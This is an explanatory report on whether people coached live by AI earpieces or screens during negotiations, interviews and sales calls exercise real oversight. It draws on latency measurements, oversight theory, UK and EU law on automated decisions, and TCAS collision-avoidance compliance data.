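# Human oversight when a person acts on live AI coaching

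## What live AI coaching is and where it is used

In live AI coaching, an AI system gives a person suggestions during a task, quickly enough for the person to act on them at once. The task may be a price negotiation, a job interview, a sales call or a session at a trading desk. Each suggestion, called a cue, can arrive as speech in an earpiece, as text on a screen or in a pair of glasses, or as a signal such as a coloured light. The person on the other side of the conversation or trade, called the counterpart, may not know about the coaching. Consumer products of this kind drew wide attention in 2025, and by late 2026 startups were selling them to the sales teams of large companies. The person being coached still formally makes every decision. It is harder to tell whether that person oversees the AI or only passes on its output, and much of the difficulty comes from timing.

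### One cue in a price negotiation

For example, a purchasing manager is on a call with a supplier, who says, "One-forty a unit, and I can't go lower." A synthetic voice in the manager's earpiece says, "Offer 120," and the manager tells the supplier, "We could do 120."

To produce a cue, the system picks up the supplier's sentence through a microphone, and a speech recogniser turns it into text as the supplier speaks. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-ear assistant that does this on a laptop chip and whispers one to three words to its wearer. Its recogniser takes in sound in pieces of 960 milliseconds (ms) and processes each in about 20 ms, so nearly all the delay at this stage comes from waiting for the speech itself.

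Next, the software has to decide whether the supplier has finished speaking or only paused for breath. This is slow because both sound like silence. Braun (2026), in *Voice-Light*, measured a median of 502 ms for this step. Braun's system is a voice agent that answers the speaker directly, but it follows the same steps as an AI coach until audio plays.

An assistant that volunteers cues also needs a way to judge when the wearer wants one. Chen and colleagues use a small model to check at each silence whether help seems due, and a larger model to then write the cue or withhold it. In 100 recorded mock interviews totaling 1,324 turns, the small model flagged a need for help 222 times and the larger one produced 101 cues. A wearer of such a device therefore gets no cue most of the time, and the software determines these silences as much as it determines the cues.

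Writing the reply takes a few hundred milliseconds. Braun measured a median of 336 ms to the language model's first word. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports 278 to 784 ms for the same step through cloud services. The text must then be turned into speech, unless it is shown on a screen. This took 444 ms in Braun's system, about 220 ms in the enterprise tutorial, and only 37 ms for Chen and colleagues' very short whispers.

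In well-built systems, the total delay is less than the sum of these figures because the system begins drafting before it is sure the speaker has stopped. Braun's median from the end of speech to audible playback was 836 ms, based on a handful of sessions with one operator, and the enterprise tutorial gives about 755 ms to the first audio. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on a speech model, reports slower averages for consumer voice products in March 2026: 1.4 seconds for ChatGPT Voice, 2.3 for Grok and 4.0 for Gemini Live, with only five measurements each.

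The manager then has to hear the cue and respond. A two-word cue lasts about 0.7 seconds in the dialogues on which Chen and colleagues trained their assistant. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, review decades of laboratory work on how long people take to start speaking. Choosing between two prepared responses takes about 350 ms, and planning a new word takes 600 ms or more. With good equipment, the manager therefore begins to answer about two seconds after the supplier stops.

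Levinson and Torreira put the usual gap between speakers at around 200 ms. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a ten-language comparison that found a mean gap of 208 ms for answers to yes-or-no questions, with Japanese speakers at 7 ms and Danish speakers at 469 ms. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites newer work on 24 languages that found an average of 59 ms, so the usual gap may be shorter than 200 ms. People manage such short gaps because they plan their answer while the other person is still talking. Someone who waits for a cue loses that head start and takes roughly ten times as long as normal to respond.

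Listeners read meaning into the delay. Gaps of 700 ms or more tend to precede unwelcome answers, according to Levinson and Torreira, who reproduce a phone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and supplies the answer himself: "Probably not." (A buyer who goes quiet after hearing a price may not mind giving that impression.)

Ordinary chat is a strict standard for judging delays, though. When Chen and colleagues had 15 people answer questions about material they had just read, the participants took 3.29 seconds to start answering without help, 4.89 seconds with whispered cues, and between 11 and 14 seconds when they had to consult a chatbot themselves. The cues added about a second and a half to an already long pause, and a counterpart could easily take the extra time for thought. The usual pause before replying to a price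 offer is probably longer than in small talk but shorter than in a memory test.

Oversight is awkward because checking a cue takes time out of the same silence. If the manager considers whether 120 is a sensible figure, the supplier has to wait.

### Neighbours of live coaching

*Convo real-time sales assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) describes Convo, a sales assistant from November 2026 that reminds a salesperson before a call what the client said last time, listens during the call and suggests responses, and writes a summary afterwards. Only the suggestions during the call are live coaching. Salespeople have time to question advice they receive before a call, and a review afterwards can improve the next call but can't change what was already said.

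At the other edge, AI agents act alone. Fireflies, a meeting-software company, sells voice agents that conduct screening, sales and support calls themselves. The company counts 40,000 such calls in 97 countries, according to *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's Claude can now join a video meeting and prepare documents while people talk, according to *Anthropic launches AI that starts working before your meeting ends* (Lacsina, 2026). In these cases the AI's words take effect without anyone repeating them. In live coaching, a person always has to carry out the action, which is why people describe it as keeping a human in the loop.

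### What "in the loop" leaves open

A human in the loop is a person who must act on or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Live coaching has one almost by definition, since an earpiece cannot make an offer. But this only means that the output passes through someone. If the cue had been "offer 130" and the manager would have offered 130 just as readily, the manager is a relay. A relay is a person whose actions follow the cues and would change if the cues changed, whatever that person knows or thinks. A relay can be experienced, attentive and fully convinced that the advice is good. Oversight is nominal when someone has the title and liability of a decision-maker but does not affect which actions are taken.

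"Oversight" can refer to two separate questions, whether the person improves on the results of the AI's cues alone and whether the person could stop a bad action. Good average results do not answer the second question. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants answered 87 percent of questions correctly with whispered cues and 37 percent without them, but this does not show what they would have done with a wrong cue.

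A command cue, such as "Offer 120", gives an instruction, while a status cue, such as "their last three offers fell by five each", reports a fact and leaves the action to the person. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) gives a fuller example of status cues, from an experiment in which people acted as tenants negotiating a rental contract with an AI landlord. A second AI model read the exchange and, within about 1.4 seconds, updated a display of how the talks stood. The tenant still had to work out the next offer.

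The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in use. If an interviewer asks for a date and the earpiece supplies one, the cue is formally a fact, but the only obvious thing to do with it is say it. A participant in *ChatMuse* (2026), a study of an assistant that offered ideas during group conversation, knew that the prompts were only suggestions but still reported, "I feel pressure to respond and relate to the instructions". This is one person's remark, but it suggests that a user can experience optional prompts as instructions.

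The hazard is generally called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. The second form is easier to overlook than following a bad cue. If the supplier slips in a longer delivery time and the earpiece stays quiet, the manager may let it pass because they have come to assume that silence means nothing is wrong.

### The products

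Help with job interviews was the first use of live AI coaching to draw public attention. Early in 2025 Chungin "Roy" Lee, then a student at Columbia University, built Interview Coder, a program that watched the user's screen during a technical interview, sent the problem to ChatGPT and displayed the answer over the screen. Columbia suspended Lee at the end of March. Morris (2025) reported in *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool* that on 20 April Lee announced $5.3 million in funding for Cluely, a broader version priced at $20 a month. The other party on a video call cannot see Cluely's window. The company's launch manifesto also listed sales calls, meetings and negotiations as uses, though cheating in interviews made the headlines.

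A reporter for 404 Media (2025) tried Cluely that week in a mock interview with a colleague. After each question the reporter pressed a key, and the program displayed a script in bright white to read out word for word, with the AI's reasoning in darker text underneath. The script was close to a pure command cue, and the layout made the reasoning easy to overlook. Each answer took 20 seconds to appear, and the two stared at each other while they waited. Lee told the reporter that removing the delay was the company's top priority. Judging by the timings that other developers achieved in 2026, delay is no longer much of an obstacle.

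Some live coaching products are made for sales teams. The startup Othello raised $8 million in October 2026 for live coaching on sales calls, and AlleyWatch's *Othello Raises $8M to Close the Gap* (2026) lists Microsoft, Capital One and Lyft as users. Its founder, Jared Zelman, got the idea after asking a friend to hold up cue cards during calls. Another product, Convo, draws suggested responses from a company's uploaded documents and past calls, and tracks whether the salesperson has asked the questions on a standard checklist. Call-centre software also shows suggested replies beside the conversation, which the employee can use, change or ignore.

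The glasses that big manufacturers sell are a little behind. *SocialMind* (2024), a research system, generated suggestions from a live conversation, including the other person's nonverbal behaviour, and showed them on the wearer's lenses. The teleprompter that Meta announced for its Ray-Ban Display glasses in *CES 2026* (2026) just shows text that the wearer has pasted into a phone app beforehand and moves through with a wristband. A teleprompter differs from a live coach only in where the text comes from. PetaPixel's *Meta Adds Teleprompter to Ray-Ban Display Glasses, Pauses International Rollout* (2026) points out that listeners will not know that the speaker is reading.

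### Who could stop a bad cue

In the supplier example, the speech recogniser might hear "one-forty" when the price was "one-fourteen". The model would then reason correctly from the wrong number, and the manager would hear "Offer 120", which is six more than the supplier asked for. This is an ordinary kind of failure. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), who build voice agents for patient calls, trace many apparent reasoning errors to input errors such as a misheard medication or a swapped digit.

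The manager, who is the person being coached, is best placed to catch this because they heard the real price. But they have perhaps a second to notice the mismatch while the supplier waits for an answer, and they can't see the transcript the model worked from.

The manager's employer has more power, since it chose the product, may have supplied the documents behind the cues, and can switch the product off. But unless a supervisor is listening live, the employer won't learn about the 120 until it sees the call record or the invoice. Some coached people have no employer behind them. When a job candidate uses Cluely, the company with the most reason to care is the counterpart.

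The counterpart can refuse an offer or ask the reason for it, which sometimes exposes a mistake, but this is a weak safeguard. The supplier hears a finished sentence with no sign of where it came from. In *Just Between Us?* (2026), a study of a private AI channel in a shared game, some fellow players noticed nothing, and one had never thought to look at the other player's ear. In *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face* (Loeffler, 2026), Irtaza Shahid, a researcher at the audio company Hearvana, says that people wearing smart glasses know about the device but those around them may not. A supplier who asks for 114 and is offered 120 also has good reason to accept without question.

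Counting how often people accept suggestions will not reveal any of this, since the manager who says "120" counts as a satisfied user. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) recommends studying whether wearers can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while they continue their task. For live coaching, the same test needs to cover all three parties and establish which of them can stop a wrong cue while the counterpart is waiting.

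## What a human in the loop is supposed to contribute

A purchasing manager who hears "Offer 120" after the supplier has asked for 114 can avoid the bad offer only by noticing the mistake, thinking of something else to say, and saying it before the pause becomes awkward. Putting a person between the AI and the supplier does not guarantee that they will do any of this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what else the person needs, based on the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

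### Four conditions for effective oversight

On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. First, the overseer must have causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A person who can only watch lacks it, as does a person with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Second, the overseer must have epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and pick an action that reduces it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. People lose it when they are exhausted, or when the job is so dull that their attention drifts. Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risks and giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected.

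Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, a person's oversight is effective when they are morally responsible and also have fitting intentions. Competence makes a person more likely to meet these conditions, so Sterz and colleagues don't treat it as a separate one. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires.

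The manager on the supplier call has causal power, since only they can say "120", and has self-control unless they are very tired. Their epistemic access is incomplete, because they heard the real price but can't see that the model worked from the wrong one. They intend to get a good deal and may never have thought of checking the AI.

Speed alone does not rule out oversight on this account. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. But the danger in the factory is visible and the remedy is always the same button, whereas in a negotiation a bad cue sounds just like a good one and the right response differs each time. Sterz and colleagues also warn that having only a few seconds to react can undermine epistemic access, and that an override available for a split second may not count as an override.

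### A checklist for live coaching

Live coaching needs a more detailed list than these four conditions, because the person being coached also carries out the action, and because people want a human in the loop for reasons other than catching errors. Each test below applies to a single cue, so someone may pass it for one cue and fail it for the next.

| Property | Definition | Yes-or-no test |
|---|---|---|
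| Power to refuse | The person can act differently from the cue, and doing so changes what happens | If the person ignored this cue, would a different action follow, at a cost they could accept? |
| Time to refuse | The person can check the cue and choose something else before they have to act | Could the person finish a check before the moment for acting passed? |
| Understanding of the cue | The person knows what the cue is meant to achieve and what it rests on | Could the person name a fact that would make the cue wrong? |
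| Information the AI lacks | The person knows something relevant that the AI does not have | Can the person name such a fact? |
| Independent judgement | The person forms a view without the cue's influence | Did the person have an answer in mind before the cue arrived? |
| Suitable intentions | The person wants to prevent bad actions, even at some cost to themselves | Would the person reject a harmful cue that would earn them a bonus? |
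| Answerability | The person can explain the action afterwards and faces consequences for it | Could the person give a reason other than "the AI suggested it"? |
| Human speed | The AI's output takes effect no faster than a person can carry it out | Does every action wait for a person to perform it? |

Most of these properties affect whether the person could stop a bad action. Whether the person improves the results depends at least as much on having information the AI lacks.

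People who receive live coaching largely keep the power to refuse it, but that power can exist in name only. If an employer scores staff on how closely they follow the prompts, those who ignore one may lose a bonus. People also need an alternative to the AI's suggestion. If a job candidate has no idea how to solve a coding problem, rejecting Cluely's answer means giving no answer.

Of the things oversight needs, live coaching reduces time to refuse the most, because any check lengthens a pause that already lasts about two seconds. The pressure to reply quickly is social rather than physical, so a negotiator can say "let me look at that" and take a minute. Some of the time is therefore lost to habit or reluctance to pause, and an employer could tell its staff to take the minute.

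A two-word cue comes without reasons, so the person can understand it only as far as they can work out the reasons themselves. An experienced buyer can guess why an adviser might suggest 120 against an asking price of 140, but can't tell from the earpiece that the model used 140. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers need to understand a system's inputs as well as its outputs, and in this case the output is sensible given the input.

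Perhaps the best reason to have a person there is that they have information the AI lacks. The manager may know that the supplier has just lost its largest customer, or may be able to tell from the supplier's voice that the asking price is a bluff. The manager keeps this knowledge while being coached, but has less attention for gathering more, because listening to an earpiece makes it harder to listen to the supplier. The advantage is also narrowing as developers give their systems more information.

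Independent judgement is difficult because the cue tends to arrive just as the person would be forming a judgement. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a computed score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. A high score anchors the judge, who becomes more alert to evidence that fits it. A price suggested in a negotiator's ear could easily have the same effect. They cite two possible remedies: making people think about a case for a while before they decide, and withholding the AI's output until they have made up their minds. Neither fits into a two-second pause, but a negotiator can settle on a target and a limit before the call and compare each cue with those.

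The coached person usually has the intentions of a user, not an overseer. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, giving the example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness by the software that ranks them. The conflict is sharper for a salesperson on commission, who benefits from a misleading cue if it closes the sale and whom nobody has asked to protect the customer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent conflicts of interest, but proposes that making oversight work more satisfying could make good intentions more likely. Changing how the salesperson is paid would probably help more.

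Answerability can strengthen or weaken oversight. People who expect to explain their actions may pay closer attention. But Sterz and colleagues also point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may accept its output if they think they could not explain the override well. In a coached negotiation, a manager who ignores the cue "offer 120" and loses the deal has to defend a personal judgement, but one who repeats it and loses can blame the software. Unless the software logs its cues, no one can later tell from a recording of the call which of the manager's words came from the AI.

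Human speed is the one property that a person who only repeats the AI's words still supplies in full. A manager holds one conversation at a time, while a company can run thousands of autonomous voice agents at once. If a coaching system starts giving bad advice, the damage builds up only as fast as people talk, which gives a supervisor a chance to notice. This slowness does not protect the first counterpart who hears a bad offer, and it protects less when a thousand salespeople use the same coach.

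### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

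Suppose the manager offers 120 for parts the supplier was selling at 114. The call record shows the manager making the offer, and the software company can reply that its product only makes suggestions. By Sterz and colleagues' account, the manager is responsible only as far as they had the knowledge and power to do better, whatever their contract says. The manager did hear "one-fourteen", so they are not blameless. How well the label fits depends on who chose the arrangement. It fits a call-centre worker whose employer insists on the prompts much better than it fits a job candidate who bought Cluely to cheat.

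People in this position may also stop feeling responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that kept running into trouble. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the final video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

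Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two or more. They also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome, but they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible. Participants with four or six available actions felt no more responsible than those with two.

The single-action group also decided fastest and chose correctly most often, but in the first nine videos the one action the AI left them was always the right one. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that they could catch a bad recommendation. Across the four groups combined, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

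A coached negotiator can always say something else, so they are not quite in the position of the single-action group. But a single command cue, with a counterpart waiting, could feel much the same, and the negotiator would then feel less responsible while remaining just as liable. The experiment also implies that showing users two suggested replies might make them feel responsible again without helping them tell which one is wrong. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy a legal requirement.

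### Deciding in advance to obey

Some people follow cues without reviewing each one because they have made an advance decision to obey, a considered choice before the event to follow a defined class of cues. Before the call, the manager might decide to follow any price cue up to 125 and to handle delivery terms alone. On hearing "Offer 120", the manager repeats it at once. For that cue the manager is a relay, because they would have repeated "118" just as readily if that had been the cue. Unlike someone who has drifted into compliance, though, the manager can say which cues the decision covers, why, and what would end it.

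In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person has good reason to defer to an authority if they would act better, by their own standards, by following its directives than by working out each case themselves. The directive then replaces the person's own weighing of the case, and someone who reconsiders the question every time loses the benefit. Airlines train pilots to obey collision-avoidance commands immediately for much the same reason.

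Sterz and colleagues offer some support for calling this oversight. Their definition includes influence at any stage of a system's life, such as adjusting its settings, and they suggest that people may oversee better when they review only a selection of outputs. A manager who leaves prices to the coach has more attention for delivery terms. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026, also accepted that a person can make a decision in advance. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO treats it as a human decision when a business chooses which payment cards to accept and software applies the rule.

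In the same draft, however, the ICO says that designing or building a system does not count as human involvement in its decisions, because the work happens long before any real case and can't change a particular outcome. The two positions are compatible. A business that lists the cards it accepts knows what will happen to every card, while a manager who agrees to follow price cues has approved a source of prices without knowing which price they will offer.

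One practical objection is that Raz's condition depends on evidence that the coach does better than the manager on this kind of cue, which few buyers will have for a recently installed product. Another is that people don't foresee events like the misheard price when they set the rule.

Raz's own distinction between great and clear mistakes partly answers this. A long sum can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing unless they redo it. But if exactly one of the numbers has a fraction and the total comes out whole, anyone can see the mistake, however small. Offering 120 when the asking price is 114 is a clear mistake, because a buyer can tell without recalculating anything that they shouldn't bid above the asking price. An advance decision can include exceptions like this one, which a person can check in a second. The person would still have to listen for these exceptions, and Sterz and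 colleagues note that long experience of a reliable system breeds "learned carelessness".

A person who decides something beforehand has control, but only over what they decided. The manager set the limit of 125 and delegated the choice of price below it to the AI. This may be sensible if the company could accept the worst price within the limit. A manager who reviews the calls each week and revises the limit is also overseeing the coach, but can prevent only future bad offers. If the employer made the rule and the manager merely follows it, the employer holds the control and should answer for the results.

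### Legal tests of human involvement

The UK has a statutory test for whether a human takes part in a decision. It took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The provisions cover significant decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person whose data the organisation uses.

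An organisation may usually make such decisions without a human, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must then inform the person, let them give their side and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The older UK rule generally banned these decisions, with some exceptions.

The statute does not define "meaningful", although ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 lists five criteria. The human should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, have the training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The criteria cover the power and time to refuse and most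 of what the checklist calls understanding. They omit independent judgement, so a reviewer could meet all five even after being anchored by the machine's answer.

The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still describes the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A separate statutory code of practice is due (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making*, 2026).

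The ICO also compared what employers said about their recruitment software with how they used it. It spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence pointed to solely automated ones. In one case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but studies the green candidates and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicks the button.

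These employers volunteered, and the ICO doesn't say how many fell short, so we can't calculate a rate from the finding. But it is a reason to doubt what organisations say about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84 percent said they check automated outputs and only 2 percent reported no oversight. The hiring manager in the case study could truthfully have said the same about checking outputs. Yet that manager, using the same tool, exercised real judgement over some candidates and none over others, so it helps to apply the checklist to one cue at a time.

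Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The older UK provision shared its main wording, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a rejected applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender could not explain the score. The test depends on how closely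 the human's action follows the machine's output, which is close to asking whether the lender merely passed that output on. By the same logic, if a customer's staff rely heavily on coaching software, the company that sells it might be making their decisions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates how companies build systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Sterz and colleagues, providers must enable the overseer to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. An earpiece coach would easily meet the last two requirements, since the wearer can ignore the advice or take the earpiece out. None of the requirements gives the overseer a minimum time to decide. Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list for mixing concrete demands with vague ones and for leaving out the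 system's inputs.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in certain regulated products follow in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

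### Which rules reach a coached negotiator

None of these tests would normally reach the purchasing manager. The supplier is a company, and the data protection rules concern decisions about people. Agreeing a price for parts is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III either, so Article 14 would not cover the earpiece even after December 2027. (Financial regulation has its own tests of human intervention, which matter to a coached trader.)

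The position can change when the counterpart is an individual. The ICO lists dynamic pricing and discriminatory offers among the things that may significantly affect someone's choices. A letting agent who follows on-screen advice to tell an applicant "I'm afraid it's a no" has made a decision about that person's housing. If the agent repeats such cues without considering them, the employer is probably making solely automated decisions under the ICO's draft criteria and owes the applicant the safeguards. In the EU, the employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. Deciding in advance to obey the cues would not help the employer under either regime, because it removes the review of the individual applicant.

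The same distinction applies in job interviews. A recruiter who receives suggestions through an earpiece on how to rate a candidate is making decisions that data protection law covers, and the recruiter's software probably falls under the AI Act's employment category. A candidate who reads answers from Cluely during the call is not deciding anything about the recruiter, and none of these rules requires the candidate to exercise judgement.

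Sales staff may themselves gain some protection, because the employment category also covers software that monitors and evaluates workers. A coaching product that tracks whether salespeople ask the right questions could qualify if managers use the results to judge them. Article 14 would then require human oversight of the software's assessments of salespeople, but its advice on what to say to customers could remain outside the rules. A company that wants its negotiators to do more than repeat the software's suggestions will mostly have to require this in its own policies and its contract with the software vendor.

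## How cues are worded and timed: evidence from cockpits

Airline pilots have taken second-by-second advice from machines for decades, and investigators have recorded how they respond in far more detail than anyone has for negotiators. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is especially useful to study because it gives both kinds of cue. It begins with a status cue, a warning that another aircraft is close, and may follow with a command cue such as "Climb, climb". Regulators require pilots to obey the command in almost every case. These pilots would all be relays if an instruction to obey were enough to make someone a relay.

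### From traffic alert to command

TCAS is an onboard computer that sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses the replies to track their distance and altitude, and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. It does not account for air traffic control instructions or pilots' intentions, according to IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airlines' trade association. It can therefore predict a collision between two aircraft that are about to level off safely, a thousand feet apart.

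The status cue, "Traffic, traffic", is called a traffic advisory. When the crew members hear it, they look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows. This is a spoken command, accompanied by a red band on the cockpit display that marks the vertical speeds to avoid. Where needed, a green band marks the vertical speed to aim for. Resolution advisories cover climbing and descending but not turning.

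When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". In a year of European radar data, however, both crews received an advisory in only 172 of 1,084 encounters. In the rest, either the second aircraft lacked TCAS or the geometry required only one aircraft to move.

International standards assume that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds of the first resolution advisory, or within two and a half seconds of a change to it, and that the aircraft accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate, an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so an ideal response to "descend" takes just over eight seconds in all.

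If the first command isn't working, perhaps because the other aircraft has moved the wrong way, TCAS can reverse it with a call such as "Descend, descend now". The designers allowed these reversals only when a pilot could still use them. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that when a crew fails to respond correctly, the current version reverses the command only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first one and at least four remain before the aircraft are at their closest. A live coach could apply the same principle by withholding a correction once the negotiator has started to speak.

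Pilots may refuse a resolution advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over the advisory, but a controller's instruction or the pilot's belief that the other aircraft is in plain sight does not. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federations of controllers and pilots, adds that a pilot who refuses must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Most of these exceptions have their own alarm, so pilots can usually rely on hearing a more urgent alarm instead of working out whether the TCAS command is right.

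### Why pilots are told to obey

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who could not see the TCAS commands and repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

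The International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities then decided that TCAS would take precedence over controllers. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) attributes the failure to the lack of a shared procedure, which led to inconsistent reactions. This argument for obeying TCAS rests on consistency, and it holds even if TCAS's instructions are no better than the controller's. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller. If both crews had ignored TCAS that night, the Tupolev would probably have passed safely below the Boeing. The regulators' rule commits every crew in advance to obeying TCAS, so that each can rely on the other.

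A rule does not guarantee that crews will follow it in the moment. EUROCONTROL describes a near miss between an Airbus A319 and a small business jet. The jet's crew correctly began to climb on a TCAS command. Nine seconds later a controller told them to descend, and they did, although the climb command was still on their display. They read back the controller's instructions twice without mentioning TCAS. The two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, both descending.

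### How often pilots obey

The transponder reports each resolution advisory to the ground, so researchers can check what the aircraft did next. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, give a rate of one advisory in 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

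The original, strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed TCAS commanded. By this measure, 38 percent of crews followed the command and 34 percent flew in the opposite direction. The rest responded too weakly or too strongly.

The 34 percent figure, which the controllers' and pilots' federations repeated in their appeal, is probably far too high. Of the 348 responses in this category, 315 were to commands to level off. Crews typically receive these commands while climbing or descending fast, at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average in the cases that Michalski and Drozdowski checked. If a pilot climbing at that speed hears "Level off", takes the permitted five seconds to react and then slows the climb exactly as the standards assume, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the command. The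 strict method could easily count this as flying the wrong way. When the researchers looked into these cases, they found that most of the crews had levelled off, but late.

They therefore added a more lenient method, which allows for the five seconds and for the aircraft's motion when the command arrived. It counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft's vertical speed changed in the wrong direction. The results of the two methods are as follows, in percent:

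| Response | Strict, 8 seconds | Strict, 12 seconds | Lenient, 8 seconds | Lenient, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38 | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| Too weak | 24 | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| No response | counted as too weak or opposite | counted as too weak or opposite | 9 | 6 |
| Opposite | 34 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive | 5 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

The strict method shows a large improvement between eight and twelve seconds, but the lenient method shows none. Much of the improvement therefore likely comes from crews completing a manoeuvre they had already begun. The 12-second figures also leave out advisories that had ended by then.

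Even on the lenient method, little more than half of the crews fully carried out a command they were required to obey. Crews followed commands to climb or descend, which usually require a new manoeuvre, less often. Eight seconds into a climb command, 29 percent of crews were following it, 41 percent were responding weakly and 24 percent were not responding. If the command was still in force four seconds later, most of the crews that had not responded still hadn't.

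Crews obeyed more often when the command matched what they were already doing. They followed a climb command in 40 percent of cases if the aircraft was already climbing, in 25 percent if it was descending, and in 2 of 22 cases if it was level. This makes compliance a less reliable measure of influence, because an aircraft that was already climbing might have kept climbing without the command. Similarly, a negotiator who says "120" after hearing "Offer 120" may have been about to say it anyway.

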